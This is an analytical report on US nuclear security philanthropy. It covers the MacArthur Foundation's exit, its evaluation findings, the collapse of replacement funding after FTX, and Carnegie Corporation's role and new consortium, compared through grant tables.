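# Carnegie Corporation of New York among nuclear and technology security funders after the MacArthur Foundation's exit

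## Who paid for independent nuclear policy work before 2020

Since the early 1980s, a small group of American foundations has paid for research, unofficial diplomacy, training and advocacy meant to prevent the spread or use of nuclear weapons. For most of that time, two of the largest were Carnegie Corporation of New York ("Carnegie") and the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final three-year programme of grants, set to end in 2023. Carnegie now calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. The effect of MacArthur's departure depends on its share of the field's funding, and published estimates of that share range from about a third to more than half.

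Even by a generous estimate, all private nuclear grants totaled only $81 million a year before the MacArthur Foundation's exit. By comparison, the US government spends $63.4 billion a year on its nuclear forces, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022).

### What the grants bought

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sorts the recipients into policy-minded academics, activists and specialist policy groups like his own. He writes in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that all of them owed their careers in part to a handful of foundations.

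The Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010) covers 91 foundations and $257 million of grants. The largest share, 47 percent, went to policy analysis and research. The three biggest donors (MacArthur, Carnegie and the Smith Richardson Foundation) put 69 percent of their money into such work. The $257 million includes grants for work on civil wars and regional security as well as weapons.

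Much of this funding keeps people in the field. Experts who leave office with one president need somewhere to work until another wants them. Haynes (2010), in *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security*, draws on four years of grantmaking at MacArthur and gives the example of Rose Gottemoeller, who worked at a think tank before she led the US team that negotiated the New START arms treaty with Russia. Another grantmaker told Haynes that 14 former grantees held senior nuclear posts under President Obama. This shows that foundations backed people whom a later administration wanted to hire, but it is harder to say whether the grants changed what those people did in office. Foundations also support physicists at universities such as Harvard and Princeton who can check the work of the government's weapons laboratories, and from 2003 MacArthur set out to spend $50 million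 on training more of them.

Funders' favourite example of success is the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States paid to dismantle warheads and secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. Benedict (2004), who then ran MacArthur's security programme, credits the concept to scholars at Brookings, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere, and compares about $2 million in private funding with nearly $8 billion in government spending. That comparison favours foundations and comes from someone who worked for one. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar still had to get the law passed, and no one can now tell whether officials would have come up with the idea on their own. Still, foundations typically pay for developing a policy, and governments pay to carry it out.

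Funders also paid for unofficial dialogue between rival states. In "track 2" meetings, scholars and former officials talk without their governments in the room; "track 1.5" meetings add some serving officials. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation that MacArthur commissioned from the consultancy ORS Impact, describes US–Russian meetings that continued while official nuclear talks had stopped. One was requested by a representative of US Strategic Command, which operates the American nuclear arsenal. Participants in the Iran and North Korea dialogues sometimes carried unofficial questions and messages from the US government. The evaluation concluded that the meetings kept communication channels open, but found little sign that they changed any government's decisions.

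The same programme placed 18 fellows with nuclear training in Congress, nearly all in members' own offices. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills in 2019–2020. The evaluators call this a correlation, and a senator who takes on a nuclear fellow probably already cares about the subject.

Private money is most constrained in advocacy, because US law limits how private foundations can fund lobbying. According to Gienapp and colleagues, MacArthur could support a project that included some lobbying only if the grantee budgeted the lobbying separately, the grant was less than the project's non-lobbying costs, and MacArthur earmarked none of it for lobbying. Only one of the 91 foundations in the Peace and Security Funders Group survey, the Ploughshares Fund, funded any lobbying in 2008 and 2009, with nine grants worth $510,000. Haynes thinks the others are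 too timid, since the law leaves plenty of room to educate lawmakers.

Governments pay for some independent nuclear policy work, but an agency has little reason to finance critics of its own weapons, and scholars who depend on its money are badly placed to criticise them. Toma, a former head of the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grantmakers, adds that governments pursue national interests while a nuclear war would harm everyone, so somebody outside government has to act as a check. Voters rarely press for the work either. *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (Longley 2020) quotes Carl Robichaud, then Carnegie's nuclear programme officer, describing "a lack of natural political constituencies". In one small example, the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds, made $6.7 million in grants in 2008 and 2009, none of them for weapons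 control.

Funders can be independent of government without being neutral. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World* accuses the leading security funders of underwriting "an ambitious and highly politicized agenda" built on treaties. This is fair insofar as most of them favour arms control. But conservative foundations also fund security work, and the Peace and Security Funders Group found that they share many grantees with progressive foundations.

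### Carnegie, MacArthur and Ploughshares

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded Carnegie Corporation of New York on 9 June 1911 with an endowment of $135 million. It is a private foundation funded by its endowment, now about $5 billion, so it does not have to raise money. On 9 June 2026 it became the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. According to Ford (2026), *Carnegie Corporation of New York Changes Its Name*, the old name confused people because the foundation is not a company and does not limit its grants to New York.

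Carnegie Corporation can be confused with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a separate think tank that does research and receives grants, some of them from the Corporation. *What Would Andrew Carnegie Think?* (Ford, 2026) lists the Endowment among the more than 20 institutions that Andrew Carnegie had set up by 1911. Gottemoeller worked at the Endowment before New START.

Carnegie began making nuclear grants in 1983 with a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War, which paid for scientific and diplomatic exchanges. Longley reports that Carnegie had spent about $250 million on reducing nuclear risk by 2020.

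MacArthur, also a private foundation, made its first grants on global security in 1984. Its *Nuclear Challenges* gives its nuclear spending as $460 million over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020 under a "Big Bet", its name for a large, time-limited programme with a stated goal of transformation. The $460 million probably covers MacArthur's whole international security programme, because Longley gives almost the same total, $550 million including the Big Bet, for a much wider set of grants that included Asian security and conflict resolution. In 2008 and 2009, only $16.0 million of MacArthur's $49.7 million in peace and security grants went to controlling weapons. Comparing the $460 million with Carnegie's $250 million would therefore exaggerate MacArthur's lead.

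Ploughshares, founded in California in 1981, is a public charity that raises money from other foundations and from individuals and passes it on as grants. This gives it more freedom to lobby but less financial security. Kirsch Foundation (2002) describes it as both a grant recipient and a major funder, and records a joint project in which the two organizations hired a lobbyist. Ploughshares' grants averaged about $55,000 in 2008 and 2009, compared with $418,000 at MacArthur.

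In those two years the three organisations supplied $41.8 million of the $75.6 million that American foundations gave for weapons control, most of it nuclear. MacArthur and Carnegie each gave about $16 million, and Ploughshares gave just under $10 million.

### Donors who had already left

The field has so few large donors that each departure matters, and others left long before MacArthur. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which later dissolved, stopped funding peace and security in 2000. It had given $10 million to $12 million a year, and Benedict puts the whole field's funding at about $40 million, so the field lost a quarter or more of its money at once. The Merck Fund turned to other causes at about the same time.

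The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, started in 2001 with about $50 million a year, more than the entire field had been getting. But it often spent the money on securing nuclear material directly, for example by moving highly enriched uranium out of research laboratories in the former Yugoslavia, and American policy groups received fewer grants than people had hoped. Total spending on reducing nuclear danger can therefore rise while funding for independent analysts falls.

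The Ford Foundation announced in 2009 that it was closing its international security programme. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation made one grant of $3 million, to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and showed no interest in making more. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation entered in 2008 with an initiative it always meant to be temporary, and made its last nuclear grants in 2014. Together, the three foundations provided about a fifth of the funding for weapons control in 2008 and 2009.

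Hewlett's grants had more effect than their size suggests, if its evaluators are right. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) counts 128 grants worth $24.7 million, and credits them with helping research groups, advocates and funders run a joint campaign for New START in 2010. The evidence is mostly testimony, and 22 of the 35 people interviewed were grantees or Hewlett's own staff and advisers. Hewlett had also given $3.3 million to Ploughshares, so Hewlett's exit reduced the income of a funder that stayed.

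In 2016, as a series of international summits on nuclear security ended, Carnegie and MacArthur jointly pledged up to $25 million over two years to continue work on securing nuclear materials, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Eleven Grants to Support Nuclear Security*.

### How much of the money was MacArthur's?

MacArthur grew more important as other funders left. Gienapp and colleagues report that it had been among the three largest nuclear funders every year since 2012 and was the largest from 2016. Its share is harder to quantify because existing estimates count different things.

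Most figures for nuclear funding draw on the *Peace and Security Funding Index*, a database of foundation grants. The 2016 edition, by the Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group, records $29.8 million for nuclear issues in 2013. The 2019 edition, by the Peace and Security Funders Group and Candid, the Foundation Center's successor, records $48.1 million for 2017. *Peace and security funders awarded $377 million in 2018, study finds*, a news item reposted by Social TV, gives $52 million for 2018.

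The compilers count a grant's full value under every issue it touches, so a grant on nuclear weapons and cybersecurity adds its whole amount to both totals. They leave out grants from one listed foundation to another to avoid counting the same dollar twice. All the totals depend partly on what funders choose to report, and they miss anonymous donors.

The year in which a grant is counted affects the totals even more. The older survey of 2008 and 2009 explicitly counted grants when foundations authorised them, regardless of when they paid out the money. MacArthur's peace and security total fell from $34.2 million to $15.5 million between those years, largely because it had booked several multi-year awards in 2008. The Index seems to do the same, since its compilers enter each grant at full value, so a single year's total can look very high or very low.

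| Estimate | MacArthur | All private nuclear grants | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | about $15 million | about $47 million | 32% | Yearly average from Index data, 2014–2020 |
| Longview, from the Index | about $28 million | $51.9 million | 54% | Awards in 2018 alone |
| Longview, citing ORS Impact | about $36 million | $81 million | 45% | MacArthur's own records, with Index data for other funders |
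| Longley | not given | $37 million | not given | An early count of 2018 awards |

The $37 million figure is the easiest to dismiss because it is based on 1,471 peace and security grants, and a fuller count of the same year found more than 2,500. Longley also dates a sector-wide total of $435 million to 2019, but it is the 2017 total from the Index's 2019 edition.

Toma's average of $15 million a year, or $105 million over seven years, is close to an independent count. Gienapp and colleagues found 228 grants worth $100.8 million in MacArthur's nuclear programme from October 2014 to June 2020, a slightly shorter period. If those totals are right, MacArthur awarded more than a quarter of seven years' giving in 2018 alone ($28 million), soon after its board had endorsed a larger effort to protect nuclear treaties and norms. The 54 percent is therefore a fair description of 2018 but a poor guide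 to what grantees would lose in a normal year.

The $81 million total is hard to reconcile with the Index. Both figures appear to be for 2018: Longview Philanthropy, a donor-advice group that entered the nuclear field as MacArthur was leaving, quotes them side by side, and the evaluation's funding series ends that year. MacArthur's own records might well show more giving than the Index does, but that would explain only about $8 million of the $29 million gap. Funders other than MacArthur gave about $24 million by the Index's count and $45 million by the evaluation's, although both supposedly use Index data for them. The evaluation may include grants between foundations, which the Index excludes, or define nuclear work more broadly, but its note on sources does not settle the question. The $81 million is best treated as an upper estimate of the field's funding, and the 45 percent share should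 be quoted only with that caveat.

The best estimate of the yearly loss threatened by MacArthur's exit is about $15 million, or a third of the field's funding. MacArthur's share reached 54 percent at the height of the Big Bet. Longview treats that peak as typical when it writes that MacArthur represented "roughly half" of the sector "in recent years". Longview was explaining why it wanted to enter the field, and the larger share made the funding gap look larger. Toma was also appealing for new donors, but used the lower figure.

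Toma mapped grants from 2014 to 2020 and found that MacArthur supported a number of groups with few other major funders. MacArthur provided a third of the field's money, but its exit could cost these groups most of their funding.

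## MacArthur's exit and the failed attempt to replace its money, 2020–2024

Through the Big Bet, MacArthur wanted to get every country to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium and to eliminate existing stocks. Taken literally, this meant disarmament, since nuclear weapons need at least one of these materials. MacArthur hoped that governments would negotiate such an agreement by 2030. The programme gave $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

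The plan looked less far-fetched when MacArthur's staff drew it up. The nuclear security summits held between 2010 and 2016 had led many countries to reduce or give up their weapons-usable material. Some of MacArthur's grants tried to add to these successes in countries such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others supported what MacArthur called the nuclear regime, the treaties, institutions and habits of restraint that discourage countries from acquiring or using nuclear weapons. MacArthur expected the regime to be stable by 2025, which would give governments an opening to negotiate the larger agreement.

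Donald Trump's election in 2016 upset this plan. In September 2017 MacArthur's board agreed to put more money into protecting the regime. According to Gienapp and colleagues, MacArthur expected this spending mostly to limit the damage, yet it kept the same methods and expected outcomes. It would still judge the programme by whether it produced a breakthrough.

### What the evaluators found

ORS Impact had followed the programme since late 2017. For the 2020 evaluation, Gienapp and colleagues interviewed grantees, officials and outside experts, surveyed grantees and other funders, and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. They looked for explanations that several kinds of evidence supported. They did not try to measure the separate effect of MacArthur's money because they thought it was too entangled with everything else going on.

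They rated gains on a three-step scale: palliative gains slow a decline, stabilising gains stop it, and transformative gains improve the situation. Most of the gains they found in treaty and diplomacy work were palliative. For example, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, grantees worked with European governments on ways to give Iran some relief from American sanctions and thus a reason to stay in the deal. One grantee said it was better for the deal to die slowly than quickly.

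MacArthur had classed its work in Congress as potentially transformative, but there too the gains were mostly palliative or stabilising. Between 2016 and 2019, nuclear issues took up less than 1 percent of members' public statements. The number of members who regularly discussed them online rose from 17 to 27, but most of the 27 took positions that did not support the regime.

Work on nuclear material went better. The evaluators credit grantees with contributing to the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina, to a decision to fund research on fueling American submarines with uranium unsuitable for weapons, and to progress on Japan's surplus plutonium and on long-term storage in Finland. These results were useful but far from a global agreement. Grantees also promoted a treaty to end production of weapons material and a moratorium on highly enriched uranium in Latin America, but neither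 reached formal negotiations.

By 2020 the United States had left or was leaving three agreements that the programme had hoped to protect. The evaluators judged the regime considerably weaker than it had been when the Big Bet began. They saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to a stable regime by 2025, and none to an agreement by 2030.

The evaluators saw no path to the 2025 goal unless the political landscape improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. They listed remaining openings, such as the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the risks of new reactor designs. The 2025 target was also based on the assumption that a sympathetic president elected in 2020 would need a full term to repair the damage. Joe Biden won that election. In February 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years, and MacArthur announced its exit the same month.

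### Leaving in stages

Accounts of the exit give different dates because MacArthur left gradually. Kalionzes and Schlater, who were senior staff on the programme, place the decision at the end of 2020. The MacArthur Foundation dates its announcement to February 2021. Toma puts the announcement in June, and a Politico article spread the news widely on 19 July. Two days later Tierney (2021), in *'A big blow'*, warned supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the Center had been one of the larger recipients of MacArthur's funding. MacArthur chose its last grants in June 2022. It scheduled the final payments for the end of 2023 and expected all projects to finish in mid-2024.

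MacArthur ended the Big Bet earlier than planned and replaced it with a closing round of grants, called the capstone, worth about $30 million over three years. This cut the field's income from MacArthur by a third before the exit, from an average of $15 million a year to $10 million.

The capstone had four parts. ORS Impact interviewed 68 people and assessed the parts in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). About $4 million went to grants outside these parts.

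| Part | Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring new people into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Innovate | Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Lead | Limit the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Preserve | Give core organisations flexible support | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

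The "good" rating for Preserve is generous. The evaluators counted any amount of replacement money, yet just over half of the ten organisations had found none by the time the grants ran out. Most of the ten worried about whether they could carry on as before.

The Cultivate grants had a similar problem, because MacArthur was paying to bring people into the field while withdrawing much of the money that might have kept them there. Grantees adopted dozens of policies to make the field more diverse, and some of the people they trained found jobs in it. But a few grantees noticed that newly arrived women and people of colour were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor.

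Grantees working on deterrence had only about two years, too little time to produce much research, and American policy was moving away from arms control. MacArthur's staff concluded from this that funders should plan their exit from the start and be clear with grantees about it.

### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur's own explanation relies on the evaluation. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater write that they could not see how the programme would reach its goals in the time available. Valerie Chang, who oversaw the programme, gave much the same account in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, adding that every Big Bet is reviewed at its midpoint.

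This explains why MacArthur closed the Big Bet, but not why it stopped making nuclear grants altogether. In its summary of the evaluation, the foundation describes the report as one of several inputs to the decision and warns against misusing it as a verdict on the wider field.

In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, Daryl Kimball asks why MacArthur didn't change its goal, if it was out of reach, and fund the nuclear work that was getting results. Krepon goes further and calls the goal an unnecessary "test". He argues that nobody could have ended production of weapons material in a few years, and that a funder should count each year without a nuclear war as a success. He also points out that MacArthur was not short of money, since its assets had grown with the stock market.

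Krepon is right that the test was poor, but his alternative is too lenient. If every year without a nuclear war counts as a success for the grants, a foundation can't tell useful work from useless work until it is too late to matter. MacArthur had a reasonable complaint about a field whose results are so hard to see. Kimball's question is harder to answer, because he asked only for a goal that grantees could reach.

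Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains MacArthur's exit by its staffing. A new president, John Palfrey, took office on 1 September 2019, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *John Palfrey Named New MacArthur President* (2019), and began reviewing what the foundation funded. Emma Belcher, who had built and led the Big Bet, then left to become president of Ploughshares Fund from 1 September 2020, the month ORS Impact completed its report. Rohlfing thinks the timing was a coincidence, but Belcher's departure left nobody at MacArthur to argue for a new nuclear strategy to the board, which knew less about the subject than earlier boards and was more interested in climate change and social justice.

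Other explanations are guesses. An opinion article in The Hill suggests the board may have lost faith in step-by-step arms control. Christian Ruhl, who works on nuclear risk at the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, understood the cause to be internal politics and changing priorities, but gave no evidence. Rohlfing said she could not speak for MacArthur. Rohlfing, Kimball and Krepon also worked for organisations that MacArthur had funded, so all three had reason to prefer an explanation that did not reflect badly on the work.

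Still, Rohlfing's account fits the facts better than MacArthur's does on its own. The best evidence is the capstone. In late 2020 MacArthur wrote a new nuclear strategy that put less emphasis on policy outcomes and more on people and ideas. It could have continued with that strategy, but it decided to follow it for three years and then stop. This suggests that MacArthur ended the Big Bet because of the evaluation, but left nuclear grantmaking altogether because it preferred other causes.

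### The money that did not come

For a while the field seemed likely to lose little money. Longview began looking at nuclear grants in December 2021. It hired Carl Robichaud from Carnegie to build a programme, at first on contract and full-time from September 2022. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group, mainly to promote policies that would make a conflict between major powers less likely to turn nuclear.

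Toma's June 2022 forecast depended on Longview's arrival. Toma reasoned that MacArthur had given about $15 million a year and Longview expected to give about $10 million, so the gap after 2023 would be about $5 million a year. Until then, capstone grants would keep the total roughly level. Founders Pledge, whose Patient Philanthropy Fund had helped pay for the forecast, likewise told donors that the shortfall was smaller than some press reports implied.

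Longview had promised less than this. It had no fixed budget and gave $10 million only as a rough guide to what it could spend if its staff found enough good grants. Toma listed Longview's funding as an uncertainty, but she asked only whether it would increase.

The money was to come from the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Todd (2024), *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*. Both FTX and the Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, about two months after Robichaud started full-time. Toma's paper had praised Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, as a donor who understood political power. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, might have provided the money instead, but it had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity.

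Longview was left with two experienced grantmakers, Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel, and about $500,000 to give away in 2023. Using that figure in Toma's calculation changes the result considerably.

| | Toma's assumption: $10 million a year from Longview | Actual 2023 figure: about $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Change in 2023, with capstone grants | up $5 million | down $4.5 million |
| Yearly change after 2023 | down $5 million | down $14.5 million |
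| Yearly total for the field after 2023 | $42 million | $32.5 million |

The gap was therefore nearly three times as large as Toma forecast, and it opened a year earlier. The calculation holds every other funder constant, as Toma's did, and assumes that Longview's 2024 budget was about the same as its 2023 budget. That assumption is probably close, since Todd reports that the programme had less than $1 million on hand in May 2024. Todd's own figures are rounder and somewhat more pessimistic, and show the field's income falling from $50 million to $30 million.

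### Did the gap matter?

Toma always worried more about losing experts than about the size of the gap. Even with Longview's $10 million, she expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", since experts who leave for other work may not come back. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued similarly after the FTX money had gone that people with decades of experience would be unable to find jobs just as Russia was threatening Ukraine and China was expanding its arsenal. The field's total private income was less than a third of the budget of the film *Oppenheimer*.

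Todd asked smaller donors to give Longview's programme a total of at least $3 million a year. Three million dollars would have replaced only about a fifth of the lost funding, but it would have let Robichaud and Gentzel fund the best work MacArthur had dropped. Todd had not looked into particular grants and was unsure whether nuclear work did more good than AI safety or biosecurity.

Some readers doubted that the loss mattered. Vasco Grilo, replying to Todd, took a rough range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the world's total spending on the problem and derived an average of $4.04 billion. Private grants of $47 million come to about 1.2 percent of that, and MacArthur's $15 million to less than 0.4 percent.

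These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the top of the range is ten times the bottom. They also rest on the assumption that all spending is interchangeable. Todd answered that only philanthropists can pay for certain work, such as lobbying or policy ideas that should not come from a particular government. This seems right, because agencies have little reason to fund their own critics.

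Grilo is more persuasive in arguing that a fall in funding shows a field has become poorer, but not that the lost work was worth paying for. Grilo would rather compare results per dollar, and cites an estimate by Ruhl that doubling spending on nuclear risk would save a life for about $1,550. That would make it roughly three times as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, though Grilo believes chicken welfare campaigns are far more cost-effective still. Any such figure depends on how likely a nuclear war is and how much grants reduce that likelihood, and MacArthur's evaluators could not connect its grants to the number of weapons in the world. The estimate is therefore a weak basis for ranking the field against others, though it is a reason to take the field seriously.

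Another reason for doubt is that some grantees were in no immediate danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative spent $19.5 million in 2022 against income of $14 million, but it had net assets of $79 million, enough for about four years at that rate of spending. Few policy groups have such large reserves. The Arms Control Association had a budget of $1.6 million in 2021, a quarter of it from MacArthur.

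One argument against replacing MacArthur's money is that the field needed a shake-out. When charity researchers at SoGive asked experts about replacing it, a minority said that MacArthur had spent a great deal for little effect, and that some "creative destruction" might help. Toma partly agrees. She writes that funders can keep a weak organisation on "life-support" for years by giving it enough to survive but too little to succeed, and she thought that some groups should merge or close.

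Ruhl replied that people who call the grants a failure are usually thinking of the evaluation, which covered only the bet on weapons material, not MacArthur's four decades of nuclear grants. Ruhl still saw the upheaval as a good time to steer grantees towards preventing war between the great powers. Founders Pledge told donors that when a large funder leaves, whoever replaces the money has unusual influence over what the field does next.

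But all these hopes depend on somebody replacing the money. Toma and Ruhl wanted new funders to reshape the field, but by 2024 the new funder they had in mind had less than $1 million to do it with. Without new money, a contraction tends to favour organisations with reserves and people with established names, whether or not their ideas are good. The capstone evaluators found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. They also saw older parts of the field declining before newer ones were ready to replace them.

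## Carnegie as the largest remaining funder, 2021–2026

Carnegie kept making nuclear grants after MacArthur stopped, and no other funder in the field is now of similar size. In *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026), Carnegie describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security and puts its giving since 1983 at about $180 million, in more than 620 grants.

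Carnegie's spending over four decades averages about $4.2 million a year. MacArthur's $100.8 million Big Bet averaged about $17.5 million a year, so in under six years MacArthur spent more than half of Carnegie's four-decade total. MacArthur was the largest funder in the late 2010s, and Carnegie's claim to be the largest would have been false then.

Carnegie's $180 million total is also hard to reconcile with the $250 million that Longley reported for the period to 2020. Carnegie does not adjust its total for inflation. Longley may have used an adjusted figure or a broader definition of nuclear work. Carnegie's own number is safer to use, and it implies a smaller past role for the foundation than Longley's does.

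Carnegie is very probably the largest remaining nuclear security funder today. Its board approved $8.2 million of nuclear grants at one meeting in December 2025. Ploughshares gave $3.1 million in its entire 2025 fiscal year, and Longview's nuclear programme had less than $1 million on hand in May 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has a larger budget, but it mostly runs its own projects and receives grants itself, including $1.3 million from Carnegie in 2023. An anonymous donor could still be giving more than Carnegie.

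### Did Carnegie give more after 2020?

Carnegie's announcements give running totals and individual rounds of grants, but no nuclear total for a single year. The running totals are too rough to calculate annual figures from. Carnegie put its nuclear giving since 1983 at "more than $160 million" in April 2025 and at "approximately $180 million" nine months later. It announced only $8.2 million in grants in between, though rounding could account for the rest of the increase.

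Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Grants Database* doesn't settle the matter either, because Carnegie files nuclear grants under International Peace and Security, a wider heading that also covers work on US–China relations and general news programmes. Some entries suggest growth. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks the world's nuclear arsenals, received $176,000 in 2022 and $2 million in 2024, more than its seven earlier grants since 2006 combined. But the Federation also works on other subjects, and an increase for one grantee in one year doesn't establish a trend.

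Carnegie's total giving provides an indirect check on its nuclear grants. OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Carnegie Corporation of New York*, a compilation of tax filings, shows payments for all purposes of $165 million in 2020, $123 million in 2021, $149 million in 2024 and $174 million in 2025. Until 2025, any large increase in nuclear grants would have required cuts to Carnegie's other programmes. Carnegie also complained in April 2025 that support for nuclear research had "dwindled in recent years", which suggests that it had not itself replaced much of MacArthur's money. The evidence is consistent with steady nuclear giving after 2020, but it can't rule out a moderate rise or fall.

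The Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Information for Media* reports 3,761 grants worth $1.6 billion for the ten years to September 2025. The nuclear share of that money was 2.6 percent if Carnegie spent its long-run average of $4.2 million a year on nuclear work, or 5 percent if it kept up the roughly $8 million a year it gave for weapons control in 2008 and 2009. Even if Carnegie had made every nuclear grant in its history during that decade, the share would be only 11 percent.

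Nuclear work took a much higher share of the grants approved at the December 2025 meeting, $8.2 million out of $38.5 million, or 21 percent (57 grants in total; Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025). That share is misleading as a guide to the full year, because the board meets quarterly and four such rounds would bring nuclear grants to $33 million a year, about as much as Carnegie's entire spending on international peace and security. The $8.2 million is 3.7 percent of the foundation's $221 million grant budget for the 2026 fiscal year. This is a minimum, since the board may have approved other nuclear grants later in the year.

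Eighteen of the 20 grants also run for two years, so the recipients have about $4.5 million to spend in the first year and less in the second. The database lists two of the grants as "final": $600,000 for Managing the Atom, a long-running research programme at Harvard, and $350,000 for the National Security Archive, which gets secret nuclear documents declassified. Carnegie left that word out of its public announcement. It is apparently winding down support for some established grantees while paying for new projects elsewhere.

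### Ploughshares

Ploughshares and Carnegie are the two that remain of the three funders that dominated the field in 2008 and 2009. When Ploughshares' founder died, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Sally Lilienthal, Founder of Ploughshares Fund, Dies* that Ploughshares had no endowment and had to raise its money every year. It has since built up a long-term pool of about $19 million, which now funds part of its spending.

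Ploughshares' *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025) reports that the organization spent $7.5 million in the year to June 2025, while it received $3.1 million in contributions and gained $2.0 million on its investments. Grants from its main fund fell from $4.1 million to $2.8 million in a year, and its separate Cowles Fund gave another $300,000. Ploughshares says it drew more than usual from its reserves to keep work going while other funders cut back. It can't do this indefinitely, because donors have restricted the use of all but $1.5 million of its $21.6 million in net assets.

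The $3.1 million funded 58 grants averaging about $54,000. The average was almost the same in 2008 and 2009, despite inflation since then. The two funders barely compete, since the largest of these grants was $190,000 and Carnegie's smallest nuclear grant in January 2026 was $300,000.

Ploughshares uses small grants to pay for things that a large foundation would probably not bother with. It gave Jessica Sleight $5,000 to help run a coalition against a new arms race. Another $15,000 paid to bring people from communities harmed by radiation to Washington to talk to policymakers about compensation. Advocacy groups received larger grants. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker group, received $110,000 for its work in Congress, and NIAC Action, an Iranian American group, received $50,000. Ploughshares is freer than Carnegie to fund lobbying, but it does not report how much of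 this money paid for lobbying in the legal sense.

Ploughshares has become less of a pure grantmaker, spending $2.6 million on its own activities, nearly as much as its main fund gave away. It calls much of this "field building". Its staff run coalitions on Iran, North Korea and the arms race, train young specialists through a fellowship, and in September 2025 helped launch a network of women leaders in security.

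This may be a sensible use of money in a shrinking field, since groups that can't afford to grow can at least avoid duplicating one another's work. But Ploughshares mostly cites activities as evidence for it. In March 2025, for example, Ploughshares and its partners delivered copies of Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* to every member of Congress, but it is unknown how many members read it.

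### How the consortium works

Carnegie has responded to the shortage of funders mainly by recruiting others. In April 2025 its president, Louise Richardson, announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The initial pledge was up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge, an anonymous donor and PAX sapiens, which also runs its own nuclear research programme, the Open Nuclear Network.

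The consortium is closer to a shared application process than to a common fund. For the first call, which opened in June 2025, applicants submitted a concept note of up to 1,000 words and could ask for between $50,000 and $750,000. All the members assessed each note and invited the best applicants to write a full proposal, which outside experts reviewed. Each member then decided for itself what to support and signed its own agreement with the grantee.

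Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* adds that the consortium offers matching funds for proposals that several members back. This gives funders a reason to look for projects they can agree on. It also spares applicants from pitching the same idea to each funder separately and lets a small funder draw on the larger members' expertise.

Matching money also rewards agreement, which is in tension with the consortium's stated wish for bold proposals, since an unusual idea may appeal strongly to only one funder. A grantee with three funders may also have three contracts. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) listed different limits on overheads, the share of a grant that can go towards costs such as rent and administration: 15 percent at Carnegie, usually 10 percent at Longview, and no fixed limit at Founders Pledge.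 For the second call, the members agreed on a common limit of 15 percent and promised to reduce duplicate reporting where they could.

### The first round

The first call drew nearly 500 applications, and the consortium chose twelve. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at over $68 million in total, so the $5.4 million awarded covered about 8 percent of that. Longview helped judge which proposals were promising, and it uses the figure to appeal for donors. But even if stricter judging had halved the total, the awards would have covered only about a sixth of what remained.

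When the consortium launched, Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000. Nine of the twelve awards were smaller. The members had hoped to decide by the end of September 2025, but announced the results on 29 January 2026.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) names the backers of each project but not how much each gave. Carnegie published its own contributions separately on the same day, and subtracting them from the grant totals gives the other backers' combined share.

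| Funder | Projects backed, out of 12 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | 8 | $2.99 million |
| Longview | 10 | part of $2.41 million |
| PAX sapiens | 5 | part of $2.41 million |
| Unnamed funders | 10 | part of $2.41 million |
| Founders Pledge | 1 | $40,000 |

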